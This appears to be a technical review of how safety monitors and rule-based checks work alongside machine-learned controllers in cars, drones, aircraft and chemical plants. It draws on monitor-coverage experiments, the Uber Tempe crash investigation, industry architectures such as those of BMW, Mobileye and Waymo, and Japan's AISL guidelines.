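Suppose a car crashes on 20 of 1,000 test drives without a monitor and completes the other 980. The monitor prevents 14 of the crashes by stopping the car. It also stops the car needlessly on 50 of the other drives, and on 2 of these another car hits it from behind. With the monitor, the car therefore crashes on 8 drives and completes 930. If a drive without a crash scores 1 for safety and a completed drive scores 1 for the task, the safety gain is (20 − 8) / 1,000 = 0.012, the residual hazard is 8 / 1,000 = 0.008 and the availability cost is (980 − 930) / 1,000 = 0.05. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor, here 0.02.

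Measuring only whether the monitor caught the model's errors would count all 14 crashes it prevented but miss the 2 it caused. Guerin and colleagues compared the two approaches in two experiments. In the first, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars, in 53 runs with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly. In the second, a drone had to choose an emergency landing area from 420 aerial images, and a monitor re-examined the candidate areas at higher resolution.

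| Experiment | What the evaluation counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in detecting objects | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe landing areas accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not measured |
| Drone | Safety of the area finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not measured |

The car's monitor prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Judged by detection errors, it had appeared to remove about three quarters of the hazard with little downside. The 80% figure is somewhat exaggerated, because each run counted the car as permanently stationary after an emergency stop. In the drone's case, rejecting a safe landing area can be dangerous, because there may be no other and the drone then opens its parachute wherever it is.

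Guerin and colleagues stress that such values apply only to the model tested, and that the same monitoring method may not perform as well with a different model. This caution also applies after retraining, because the retrained model is not the one that was tested.

### When a better driver makes the car less safe

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how the performance of an unchanged safety monitor varies as the model it monitors is trained further. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. The network controlled the car directly from the sensor data. The monitor, which used a laser scanner and no machine learning, tracked objects in front of the car and triggered the brakes when one came within braking distance.

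Each of the five networks drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four random variations and four levels of traffic: the default of 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, double the pedestrians, double the vehicles, or double both. The network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The team then replayed each recorded drive with the monitor and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of crashes it prevented.

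With default traffic, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Training made the network much safer overall, but the monitor ended up preventing a smaller share of its crashes. The fifth network was clearly better than the second on its own, yet the car with the monitor was slightly worse. The difference was larger in heavier traffic:

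| Traffic | Change in crash rate without monitor, stage 2 to 5 | Change in crash rate with monitor, stage 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | −42% | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | −33% | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | −26% | +18% |
| Twice both | −26% | +14% |

Averaged over the four levels, the car with the fifth network and the monitor crashed 0.174 times per km, compared with 0.154 for the second network. Using the coverage measured with the second network to predict the fifth network's crash rate would have given 0.107, which is 39% too low.

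The car was also safer with the fifth network than with the first or the fourth at every level of traffic, so more training did not generally make the car less safe. The reversal appears between the second and fifth stages, and once between neighbouring stages. In that case, with twice the pedestrians, the fourth network was safer than the third without the monitor but less safe with it. The results come from a single training run and have no confidence intervals, and an increase of 4% could easily be due to chance.

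The set-up was unrealistic in other ways too. Without the monitor, even the best network crashed about once every 3.4 km. The monitor raised false alarms in at least 0.4% of the simulation steps, which at ten steps a second means at least one every 25 seconds on average. A real car couldn't brake that often. The false alarms did no harm in the experiment because the team let the monitor brake only immediately before a crash. Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. They propose repeating the experiment with better-trained networks and several training runs.

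### Why coverage can fall

Two processes can reduce the monitor's coverage, but only one of them adds accidents. As an example of that one, suppose a controller creates 100 hazards in a year and the monitor catches 90% of them, leaving 10 accidents. After retraining, the controller creates only 40 hazards, but the monitor catches 60% of them, leaving 16 accidents.

If retraining had only removed 60 of the hazards that the monitor used to catch, the other 30 would remain, along with the 10 that it always missed. Coverage would fall to 75%, but there would still be 10 accidents. For there to be 16, retraining must also have created at least 6 hazards that the monitor cannot handle.

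The simulated car probably had both kinds of change. With default traffic, the crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per km between the second and fifth stages, while those it couldn't prevent hardly changed. With twice as many vehicles, the crashes it couldn't prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per km.

Training a model to remove known hazards can create new ones. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway improved overall after extra training on its known failures, but it also showed signs of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses some of what it had learned.

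Some training methods seem especially likely to lower coverage. The method in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) turns each intervention by the safety controller into new training data, so the learned controller practises in the situations that the safety controller already handles. This usefully reduces interruptions but does little for hazards that the safety controller doesn't recognise. Terrosi and colleagues suggest investigating whether using the monitor's alerts in training makes coverage fall further.

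This also makes it harder to reduce testing by testing the controller and monitor separately. Suppose a car may have at most one accident in 100,000 hours. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without an accident. The car also meets the target if the controller creates a hazard at most once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses at most 1% of them. Showing this takes about 3,000 hours without a hazard for the controller and 300 hazards without a miss for the monitor. Each of these claims has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has somewhat less. But the 300 hazards must be typical of those that this version of the controller creates. At one hazard in 1,000 hours, collecting them on the road takes 300,000 hours, the same as testing the whole car directly. Simulation can produce them faster, but it has to use the current controller.

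Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the ML component. If each new version must be tested on 30,000 fresh demands, monthly retraining is hardly possible. Developers can retrain less often or base the strictest claim on a part that retraining doesn't change, such as the simple shutdown channel, which may be free of faults.

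### What to test again after a change

How much to repeat depends on which evidence used the part that has changed.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Proofs about the rule, the arbiter and the interlock | The model's errors, the errors it shares with the rule, the monitor's coverage, the number of referrals and the demands on the interlock |
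| New alert threshold for the model | The model's scores on recorded data | Missed faults, false alarms and the operator's workload at the new threshold |
| New rule or limit | The model's error rates, unless its training labels came from the rule | The rule's specification and code, the errors it shares with the model, and the time left for the fallback |
| New arbiter logic | The error rates of the components | Every combination of outputs, the timing, and the switch to and from the fallback |
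| New or moved sensor | Evidence for parts that don't use its data | Every part that does, including the rule, and failures that several parts share |
| Changed brakes, load or process | Proofs that the code meets its specification | The physical assumptions behind the rule, the fallback and the model |

Engineers can easily test a new threshold for an early-warning model by recalculating its alarms from stored scores. They can't test a new threshold for a controller this way, because if the controller had braked earlier, the sensors would have recorded different data afterwards.

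The last row of the table is easy to forget because no software has changed. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes simulations in which a shield against unsafe actions kept its old settings after the vehicle changed. Collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle was heavier or had weaker brakes. Correcting the shield's settings eliminated the collisions in all the variations tested. The corrected shield intervened more often when the brakes were weaker, because it allowed for a longer braking distance. With stronger brakes, it gave the controller more freedom, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. Since a successful repair can change availability, testers should measure that again too.

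Plants can test a new early-warning model by running it alongside the old one without connecting it to the alarm. Six weeks of hourly assessments give about 1,000 results. At the error rates from the example, these would include about 20 false alarms, which is enough to notice a large increase in them. They would include only 0.05 missed faults on average, so evidence about misses has to come from recorded and simulated faults. Engineers should withhold some of these faults from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to the test.

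### What to record in service

Once the model is in service, nobody can tell straight away whether most of its outputs are right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications and describes the usual substitute, which is to watch for changes in the inputs and outputs. *Data drift* is a change in the inputs, such as when summer brings warmer cooling water than the training data contained. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. For example, after the plant switches to a new catalyst, a temperature that used to be harmless may be a sign of trouble. Statistics on the inputs can reveal data drift but may not reveal concept drift.

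A combined system offers one more indicator, which is how often the model and the rule disagree about the same plant. In the example, they disagree in about 3% of assessments. If this rises to 6%, something has changed in the plant, the sensors or one of the components, and staff should find out what. An unchanged rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the two components may have started to make the same mistakes.

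Ferreira and colleagues recommend recording all camera frames and sensor values, so that people can label them later and repeat the evaluation periodically. For a combined system, a useful record also needs:

- the versions of the model, the rule, the thresholds and the arbiter in use at the time
- the outputs of both components, including the model's score when it raised no alarm
- the arbiter's choice and the time between the first sign of danger and the response
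- every switch to the fallback, with the state of the equipment before and after it
- every demand on the interlock, and what later turned out to be true

Without the version numbers, staff would mix results from before and after retraining, and the average would describe neither system. The record must also cover hazards in which the monitor did not act. In the example with 100 hazards, retraining cuts the monitor's interventions from 90 to 24 a year. A manager who counts only interventions would conclude that the system had greatly improved, although accidents have risen from 10 to 16. The accident count alone may not reveal the problem either, because a system that averages 10 accidents a year has 16 or more in about one year in twenty by chance. Near misses are more frequent, so staff can detect the lost coverage sooner by searching the recorded sensor data for them, for example for moments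 when the car was closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance and the monitor did not act.

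## What do systems in use and accidents show?

Companies have publicly described how some of their cars and plants combine learned and rule-based parts, but these descriptions contain few measurements of how often the rule-based part has to intervene. Accident investigations can provide some of this missing information, because an outside body examines the recorded data.

### BMW: three learned detectors and a vote

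The engineering organisation SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when alerted, and at Level 4 the car does not rely on a driver to take over. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 was a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind the system in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. Werling works for BMW, and his co-authors come from two outside firms and the Technical University of Munich, so this is largely the maker's own account. They warn that they gave up some realism, especially in the numbers, to keep the examples clear.

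In their simplified version of the design, the radar, camera and laser scanner each feed a separate neural network that tracks objects. Developers train the networks on separate data. For each sensor, a written rule then checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance for its speed from objects in its lane. The car brakes if at least two of the three checks call for emergency braking. A *comfort channel* does the ordinary driving, and the emergency function takes over only if that channel hasn't reacted enough.

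In the real product, the comfort channel uses all the sensors together, and the system switches to a safe fallback path when the car violates the safety constraints calculated from at least two individual sensors. The rules can therefore override the comfort channel, but a single sensor that detects a danger can't trigger the switch. Since the rules rely on neural networks to detect obstacles, Bloomfield and Rushby would call this design unassuredly guarded.

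The vote is partly meant to reduce the amount of test data needed. In one example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours of driving, and one collision in ten is fatal. To keep deaths from this situation to at most one in a billion hours, the car must fail in no more than one encounter in two million. Werling and colleagues calculate that testing this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure. At one every 50 hours, that is 100 million hours of driving.

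Testing the sensors separately takes far less data than testing the complete car. In another example, the three sensors miss a pedestrian in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 encounters. Adding one miss to each count and two encounters to the total, to allow for the small sample, gives miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters instead of 1,000.

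As with other majority votes, the saving depends on the sensors failing independently. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors would make the failure rate three to six times higher. Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step, then model how conditions such as speed affect each sensor and simulate the whole system with those shared influences. In their example of the partly blocked lane, all three sensors detected the obstacle later when the car was travelling faster, so their misses were not independent.

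The first simulation of that example fell far short of the safety target. Severe or fatal injuries occurred about 1.1 times per million hours in this one situation, while the example's figure for human drivers was 0.15 per million hours across all situations. Much of the braking delay came from the sensor channels waiting to confirm a detection, but shortening that wait would cause more false braking. Lowering the system's top speed would make it available much less often.

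The solution was to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes, because congestion there causes vehicles to move into its path. This reduces the demand on the emergency function without better detectors, just as a better controller reduces the demand on a plant's interlock.

The example does not account for errors in estimating the car's lane. If all three checks use the same lane estimate, an error in it could make all three disregard an obstacle. The lane estimate combines camera and map data, which makes such errors less likely, but the example gives no rate for them.

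BMW no longer sells the system. According to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026), the company confirmed in March 2026, about two years after launch, that it would drop the system from the facelifted 7 Series because demand was too low to make it profitable. The option cost €5,110 in Germany and didn't work in roadworks, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3 °C. Its Level 2 replacement costs €1,450 in the iX3.

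auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* (2026) also mentions the extensive validation and monitoring that Level 3 required, and reports that Mercedes is dropping its own Level 3 system from the S-Class for technical and economic reasons. In November 2026, Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported that BMW was still developing the technology. BMW's stated reasons are commercial, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the architecture was unsafe. It does limit how much anyone can learn from its use, since only some 7 Series buyers chose the option and it worked only in slow traffic.

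### Mobileye: a guardian instead of a majority

A majority vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but Mobileye's *Driving AI* points out that it doesn't work if one system proposes turning left, another turning right and a third going straight. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers, therefore uses a scheme with three roles. BMW's engineers consider their own architecture very similar.

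Mobileye explains the scheme in a presentation, using lane location as an example. The *primary* system predicts where the lane is, and the *guardian* only checks whether that prediction is valid. If the guardian accepts the prediction, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the prediction of a separate *fallback* system. The guardian's task may be easier than the primary's, since it doesn't have to predict where the lane is.

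The presentation claims that this scheme is about as reliable as a majority vote if the three systems fail independently. Suppose each is wrong with probability ε. The car then uses a wrong prediction in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).

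These add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, which is the failure probability of a two-out-of-three vote. If each system is wrong 1% of the time, the car uses a wrong prediction about 3 times in 10,000.

The guardian gives much less protection if it tends to accept the primary's mistakes. Suppose its overall error rate is still 1%, but it accepts half of the primary's wrong predictions. The car then uses a wrong prediction about 51 times in 10,000. That is 17 times as often as before, and only half as often as with the primary alone. A guardian with the same training data or the same camera as the primary could easily have this problem.

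Mobileye tries to keep its two sensing channels from failing together by giving them different sensors. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes one channel with only cameras and another with only radar and laser scanners, each of which has to sense everything relevant to driving. Many competitors instead merge all their sensor data into a single picture, so an error in it affects everything downstream. Mobileye also writes its rules for safe distances instead of having the system learn them. Its *Compound AI* explains that these core principles don't need to be learned, and presents the written rules as a way to keep the system stable and interpretable.

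Mobileye also sets one target for the time between perception failures and another for the time between failures in driving decisions. It counts a perception error as a failure only if the error inevitably leads to a crash, and it tests components such as pedestrian detection on recordings from customers' cars. These recordings should provide a lot of data on individual detectors. The switch to the fallback still needs its own tests because it changes how the car drives.

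### NVIDIA and Waymo: checking the plans of large models

Some newer systems use one large model for most of the driving. In an *end-to-end* system, a model learns to turn sensor data into a path or steering command, without hand-written steps in between.

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs a learned driving stack with a parallel conventional safety stack. NVIDIA says the pair provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, but redundancy alone doesn't determine which stack controls the car when they disagree. If the conventional stack can only brake in an emergency, the car has a Simplex design with a narrow fallback. If the conventional stack can also reject an ordinary lane change, it affects safety and availability much more.

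The CLA won a top award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. The award is independent evidence about the whole car, but it doesn't measure how well the two stacks work together. NVIDIA's more ambitious European projects with Mercedes-Benz, Volvo, Volkswagen's van division and others include robotaxis and lorries. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of these was yet a full commercial service on public roads in October.

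Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent and considers it essential for Level 4 driving without a person, because the reasoning of a pure end-to-end system is hard to follow.

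This sounds like a rule-based monitor, but Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. The limits may be written rules, with learned software estimating whether a path will violate them.

The checker and the driver may also share information. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large foundation model that produces both the proposed paths and signals for validating them. The smaller models in the car have a similar structure. If an early part of such a model misses an obstacle, the path and the signals used to check it could both be wrong. How serious this is depends on what other information the validation layer receives.

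Waymo's example of a burning vehicle shows a different limit. The road beside the fire may be clear, so a path past it could satisfy every rule about distance and speed. Waymo uses a model trained on images and text to recognise the danger and suggest another route. A physics-based check can't replace that model, because the danger comes from the fire rather than a collision.

Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles. In its December 2025 account, it also claims less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. These figures are evidence of how the combined system performs on real roads, which the other designs here largely lack. However, they come from the company and don't isolate the effect of the validation layer. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) links that account to an effort to regain trust after Waymo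 cars were involved in the deaths of pets.

Other developers rely more on end-to-end learning. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave several reasons for this approach in October 2025. Human values are hard to write down as rules, for example when a driver has to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane. Dividing the task into perception and planning can also lose information, such as whether an animal by the road intends to cross. A single model can improve with more data without engineers redesigning the connections between modules.

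Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, disagrees. He argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest models still hallucinate, so a single end-to-end system carries risks. The two sides agree on some points, since Waymo also prefers a few large models to many small ones and complains about brittle human assumptions. Elluswamy's arguments are good reasons to let a model choose the path, but they are weaker as arguments against checking that path, because a rule that forbids driving into a solid object doesn't have to specify what to do about puddles.

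### Two demonstrations in a car park

The *Connected Dependability Cage*, a research design from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, makes disagreement itself the reason to intervene. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe two monitors for a car's learned perception:

- The *function monitor* compares the objects that several learned models have found. It considers only a zone around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance, because differences far away seldom matter.
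- The *anomaly monitor* looks for scenes unlike the training data. It uses neural networks itself, so it isn't a rule-based component.

When models disagree, the design can exclude the one that differs from the majority. When a scene is unfamiliar, it can switch to a rule-based system that groups laser points into clusters and compares each cluster's shape with simple forms, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. A remote operator can intervene if the car can't resolve the problem.

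The team tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the laser model did not classify it as a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the function monitor reported the inconsistency and the car made an emergency stop. This was sensible, because the box was a real obstacle. With only two models, there was no majority to identify the faulty one, so the test covered stopping on disagreement but not excluding the faulty model.

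In the other test, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the posture as unfamiliar, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. The team retrained the perception model with that recording and repeated the test. The model then recognised the person, and the monitor no longer triggered a stop.

This shows that recordings can help fix a known gap, but testing on nearly the same scene can't establish that the model would recognise other people lying on other roads. Before the retraining, the monitor stopped the car. Afterwards, the ordinary driving functions had to respond correctly to the person the model had recognised, and the test of the monitor didn't measure whether they did.

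Aslam and colleagues present these as qualitative tests and haven't yet validated the switch to the rule-based system. The person lying on the ground would also be a good test of that switch, because they don't look much like an upright cylinder and the rule-based system might misclassify the object that caused the switch. The system could still be safe if it treated every unexplained cluster as an obstacle.

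### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, Volvo's own emergency brake and a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019. The report is particularly valuable because the investigators could examine the system's recorded data.

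| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification changed several times between vehicle, bicycle and other object |
| 1.5 s | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised that a bicycle was moving into the car's path, and a one-second delay began |
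| 0.2 s | The delay ended, a warning sounded and the car began to slow down gently |
| 0.02 s | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 43 mph (19 m/s) and was more than 100 m away when it first detected Herzberg, so it had ample room to stop. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was crossing the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

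The classifier, which was presumably learned, made the initial mistakes, but written rules made their consequences worse. Uber had introduced the one-second delay, called *action suppression*, because the system raised too many false alarms. During the delay, the system suppressed braking while it checked the danger or the operator took over. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it only warned the operator and slowed the car gradually.

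With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 23 m from Herzberg. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the system's limit, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 15 mph. Brakes take time to build up force, so 15 mph is optimistic, but even a smaller reduction could have made the crash less severe. A persistence timer, which does little harm in a slow chemical process, used up most of the remaining time here.

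Volvo's emergency brake might have helped, but Uber's design disabled it whenever the automated system was driving. Uber told the NTSB it did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and because the brake module had no way to prioritize their commands if both sent them. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

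The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking at her phone for much of the drive. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

A fault tree that treated Uber's system, Volvo's brake and the operator as three independent protections would have greatly underestimated the risk. If each failed in one emergency in ten, the tree would give a rate of one in 1,000 for all three failing together. But Volvo's brake was off and Uber's system was waiting for the operator, so the real rate would be close to one in ten. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's emergency brake active during automated driving.

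### Aircraft: proving where a network can be trusted

The original version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses large lookup tables that engineers calculate in advance by optimisation. For each combination of distance, direction and speed, the tables give a score for each possible instruction, such as a gentle left turn or a sharp right turn. Anyone checking a neural network for this system therefore has the unusual advantage of a reference answer for every entry in the tables.

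The tables of an early prototype needed more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to approximate the tables. However, even a close approximation can give the wrong instruction near the boundaries where the correct one changes from a left turn to a right turn.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, found encounters in which the networks' instructions led to a collision, even when they assumed perfect sensors, immediate and ideal manoeuvres, and another aircraft flying straight ahead. The finding doesn't apply to the lookup-table system itself, or necessarily to later networks.

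Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, propose a hybrid that keeps part of the tables. They divide the possible situations into small boxes. Before flight, a verification tool tries to prove that the network's instruction is acceptable throughout each box, judged against the tables. The aircraft uses the network in boxes where the proof succeeds and the retained tables everywhere else.

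The arbiter uses the tables wherever the network has not been proved acceptable, so it only has to identify the current box. It doesn't need to detect errors during the flight, because the comparison took place beforehand. The memory saved depends on how many proofs succeed. If they succeed for 90% of a 2-gigabyte table, the system still has to store about 200 megabytes of it, plus the networks and a record of which boxes to trust.

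The guarantee depends on the quality of the tables and the sensor data. If the tables contain a poor instruction, a network that reproduces them faithfully will give it too. The method also needs a reference answer for every possible input, so it can't be used for most camera-based tasks, where nobody has a table with the right answer for every image.

Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, used a neural network to guide a taxiing aircraft. They surrounded the network with several different monitors and used formal methods to generate critical components directly from their specifications. In their demonstration, the switching architecture kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. This supports the design for the defects they tried, but a demonstration can't provide a failure rate for all the lighting, markings and weather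 at real airports.

### Process plants: models that move the valves

Two Japanese projects have gone beyond early warning and let a learned controller operate part of a plant. Both are among the practical examples that accompany the Liaison Council's guidelines. In these examples, companies record their own reliability assessments, but they use a common template that makes the assessments easier to compare.

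ENEOS and Preferred Networks announced that their model, mentioned earlier, had been running a butadiene extraction unit at the Kawasaki refinery continuously since January 2023. The model controls the process within its normal range, and the plant's interlocks override the model only if the process leaves that range.

Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR used reinforcement learning to control a distillation column. Operators had previously adjusted its valves by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't manage the task. In early 2022, the learned controller ran the column for 35 days, with the conventional control system and its safety functions still in place.

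The plant later passed to ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the controller in 2023. Yokogawa reported that the controller used about 40% less steam than manual control. In 2025, Yokogawa announced that Aramco had put several controllers of the same type into service at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

These results are good evidence that learned controllers can work for long periods and save energy, but weaker evidence about safety. A 35-day run is 840 hours. If no dangerous demand on the interlock occurred in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such demands would still be about one per 280 hours. Years of operation could support a much stronger claim, but only if the companies recorded every demand on the interlock and every operator takeover.

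### What the companies have not published

The table compares who has the final say in each system and where the evidence comes from.

| System | Learned part | What can override it | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Object tracking from each sensor | Distance rules for at least two sensors | BMW's method, with illustrative figures |
| Mobileye | Perception | The guardian, which selects the fallback | Mobileye's descriptions and calculation |
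| NVIDIA in the Mercedes CLA | End-to-end driving | A conventional safety stack, with unclear priority | NVIDIA's description and a rating of the whole car |
| Waymo | Driving model | A partly learned validation layer | Waymo's crash statistics |
| Connected Dependability Cage | Several perception models | Two monitors, one of them learned | Two tests by its developers |
| Uber test car | Probably object classification | The operator, with Volvo's brake disabled | An official accident investigation |
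| Hybrid ACAS Xu | Imitation of the tables | The tables, where no proof exists | Its developers' research |
| ENEOS and Yokogawa controllers | Process control | Interlocks | The companies' operating results |

The plants have the clearest separation between the learned part and the final check. In the cars, the final check often depends on learned perception. The networks in the hybrid ACAS Xu can be checked in advance only because someone has already calculated the right answers.

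Several of the designs also give up some protection to reduce false alarms and make the system more usable. BMW's channels wait to confirm a detection, the Dependability Cage ignores disagreements outside a small zone, and Uber's system suppressed braking for one second. BMW's example included the resulting delay in its risk calculation, whereas Uber relied on the operator to compensate for its delay.

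Waymo's two accounts give no figure for how often the validation layer rejects a path, and the numbers in BMW's paper are only illustrative. Comparable public figures for the other commercial systems also appear to be missing. The most useful ones would be:

- how often the learned and rule-based parts disagree, per hour or per mile
- how often the rule-based part overrides the learned one, and how many of those overrides prevented harm
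- how often both parts missed the same danger
- how these rates changed after each retraining

Crash rates don't show how often a learned planner proposes a dangerous path or how often its checker stops one. Suppose one company's planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 miles, and its checker stops 99.9% of them. Another company's planner does so once in a million miles, and its checker stops 90%. Both cars crash once in 10 million miles. But if retraining changes the dangerous paths so that each checker stops only half of them, the first car will crash once in 20,000 miles and the second once in 2 million.

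## What do standards and regulators require?

Engineers often want to relax the requirements on a learned model because a rule or a person can catch its mistakes. Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes has a fixed procedure for determining how far a safeguard can relax those requirements. International documents mostly leave this to the designers' own safety analysis.

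### The Japanese procedure

The Council's guidelines are official advice, not law. Following them doesn't release plant owners from their legal obligations or establish conformity with IEC 61511. The procedure gives each model an *AI safety level* (AISL) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, which expresses how strictly the model must avoid dangerous misjudgements.

An assessor starts by working out whether the plant needs a new SIL assessment, the analysis that determines how dependable each safety function must be. It normally does if the functional safety standards apply to the equipment. The assessor can skip this analysis if, for example, a HAZOP study found no dangerous scenario that the model could cause or spread, or if proven independent systems keep the plant safe whatever the model does. A simple table then gives the level, based on the worst harm a misjudgement could do and on what people do with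 the model's output. The Council distinguishes three kinds of human involvement:

- *No human alternative*: the model's output goes directly into operation or maintenance.
- *Human confirmation*: the model makes a judgement, but a person always checks it and makes the final decision.
- *Supplementary information*: the model makes no judgement of its own and only informs a person who does.

| Worst harm from a misjudgement | No human alternative | Human confirmation | Supplementary information |
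|---|---|---|---|
| I: death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| II: injuries that need medical attention, or direct damage of at least 10 million yen | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 |
| III: scratches, or direct damage below 10 million yen | SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| III′: as III, but the people at risk can easily avoid the harm | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
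| IV: no injury and insignificant damage | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

Suppose a wrong output could at worst scratch a worker or cause 5 million yen of damage, which is severity III. If the model sets a valve directly, the plant needs a full SIL assessment. The model is then AISL 1 if the assessment assigns it SIL 1, and AISL 0.2 if it assigns none. If an operator confirms every setting instead, the table gives AISL 0.2 without the full assessment.

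An external safety mechanism lowers that 0.2 to 0.1. To qualify, the mechanism has to operate at all times, and engineers have to base its design on a SIL assessment. If the mechanism is software, the Council also calls for special attention to its independence from the model. The one-step reduction applies only where the table gives a level. Where the table requires a SIL assessment instead, the mechanism can reduce what the model has to achieve within that assessment.

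### What a lower level changes

The levels affect how developers must work. At AISL 0.1, they must investigate and record the causes of major quality problems. At AISL 0.2, they must analyse these risks more completely, including their effect on the whole system, and document the results. The requirements for training data, testing and maintenance differ in similar ways.

The reduction sometimes changes very little, because the Council also sets a level for the model's performance and applies the stricter of the two sets of requirements. The operating model from ENEOS and Preferred Networks has the highest performance level for maintaining production and energy efficiency. That level requires the same development practices as AISL 0.2. If a safety mechanism lowered such a model from 0.2 to 0.1, only one of the eight groups of requirements could become less strict, the one about how well the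 data reflect the frequency of different situations.

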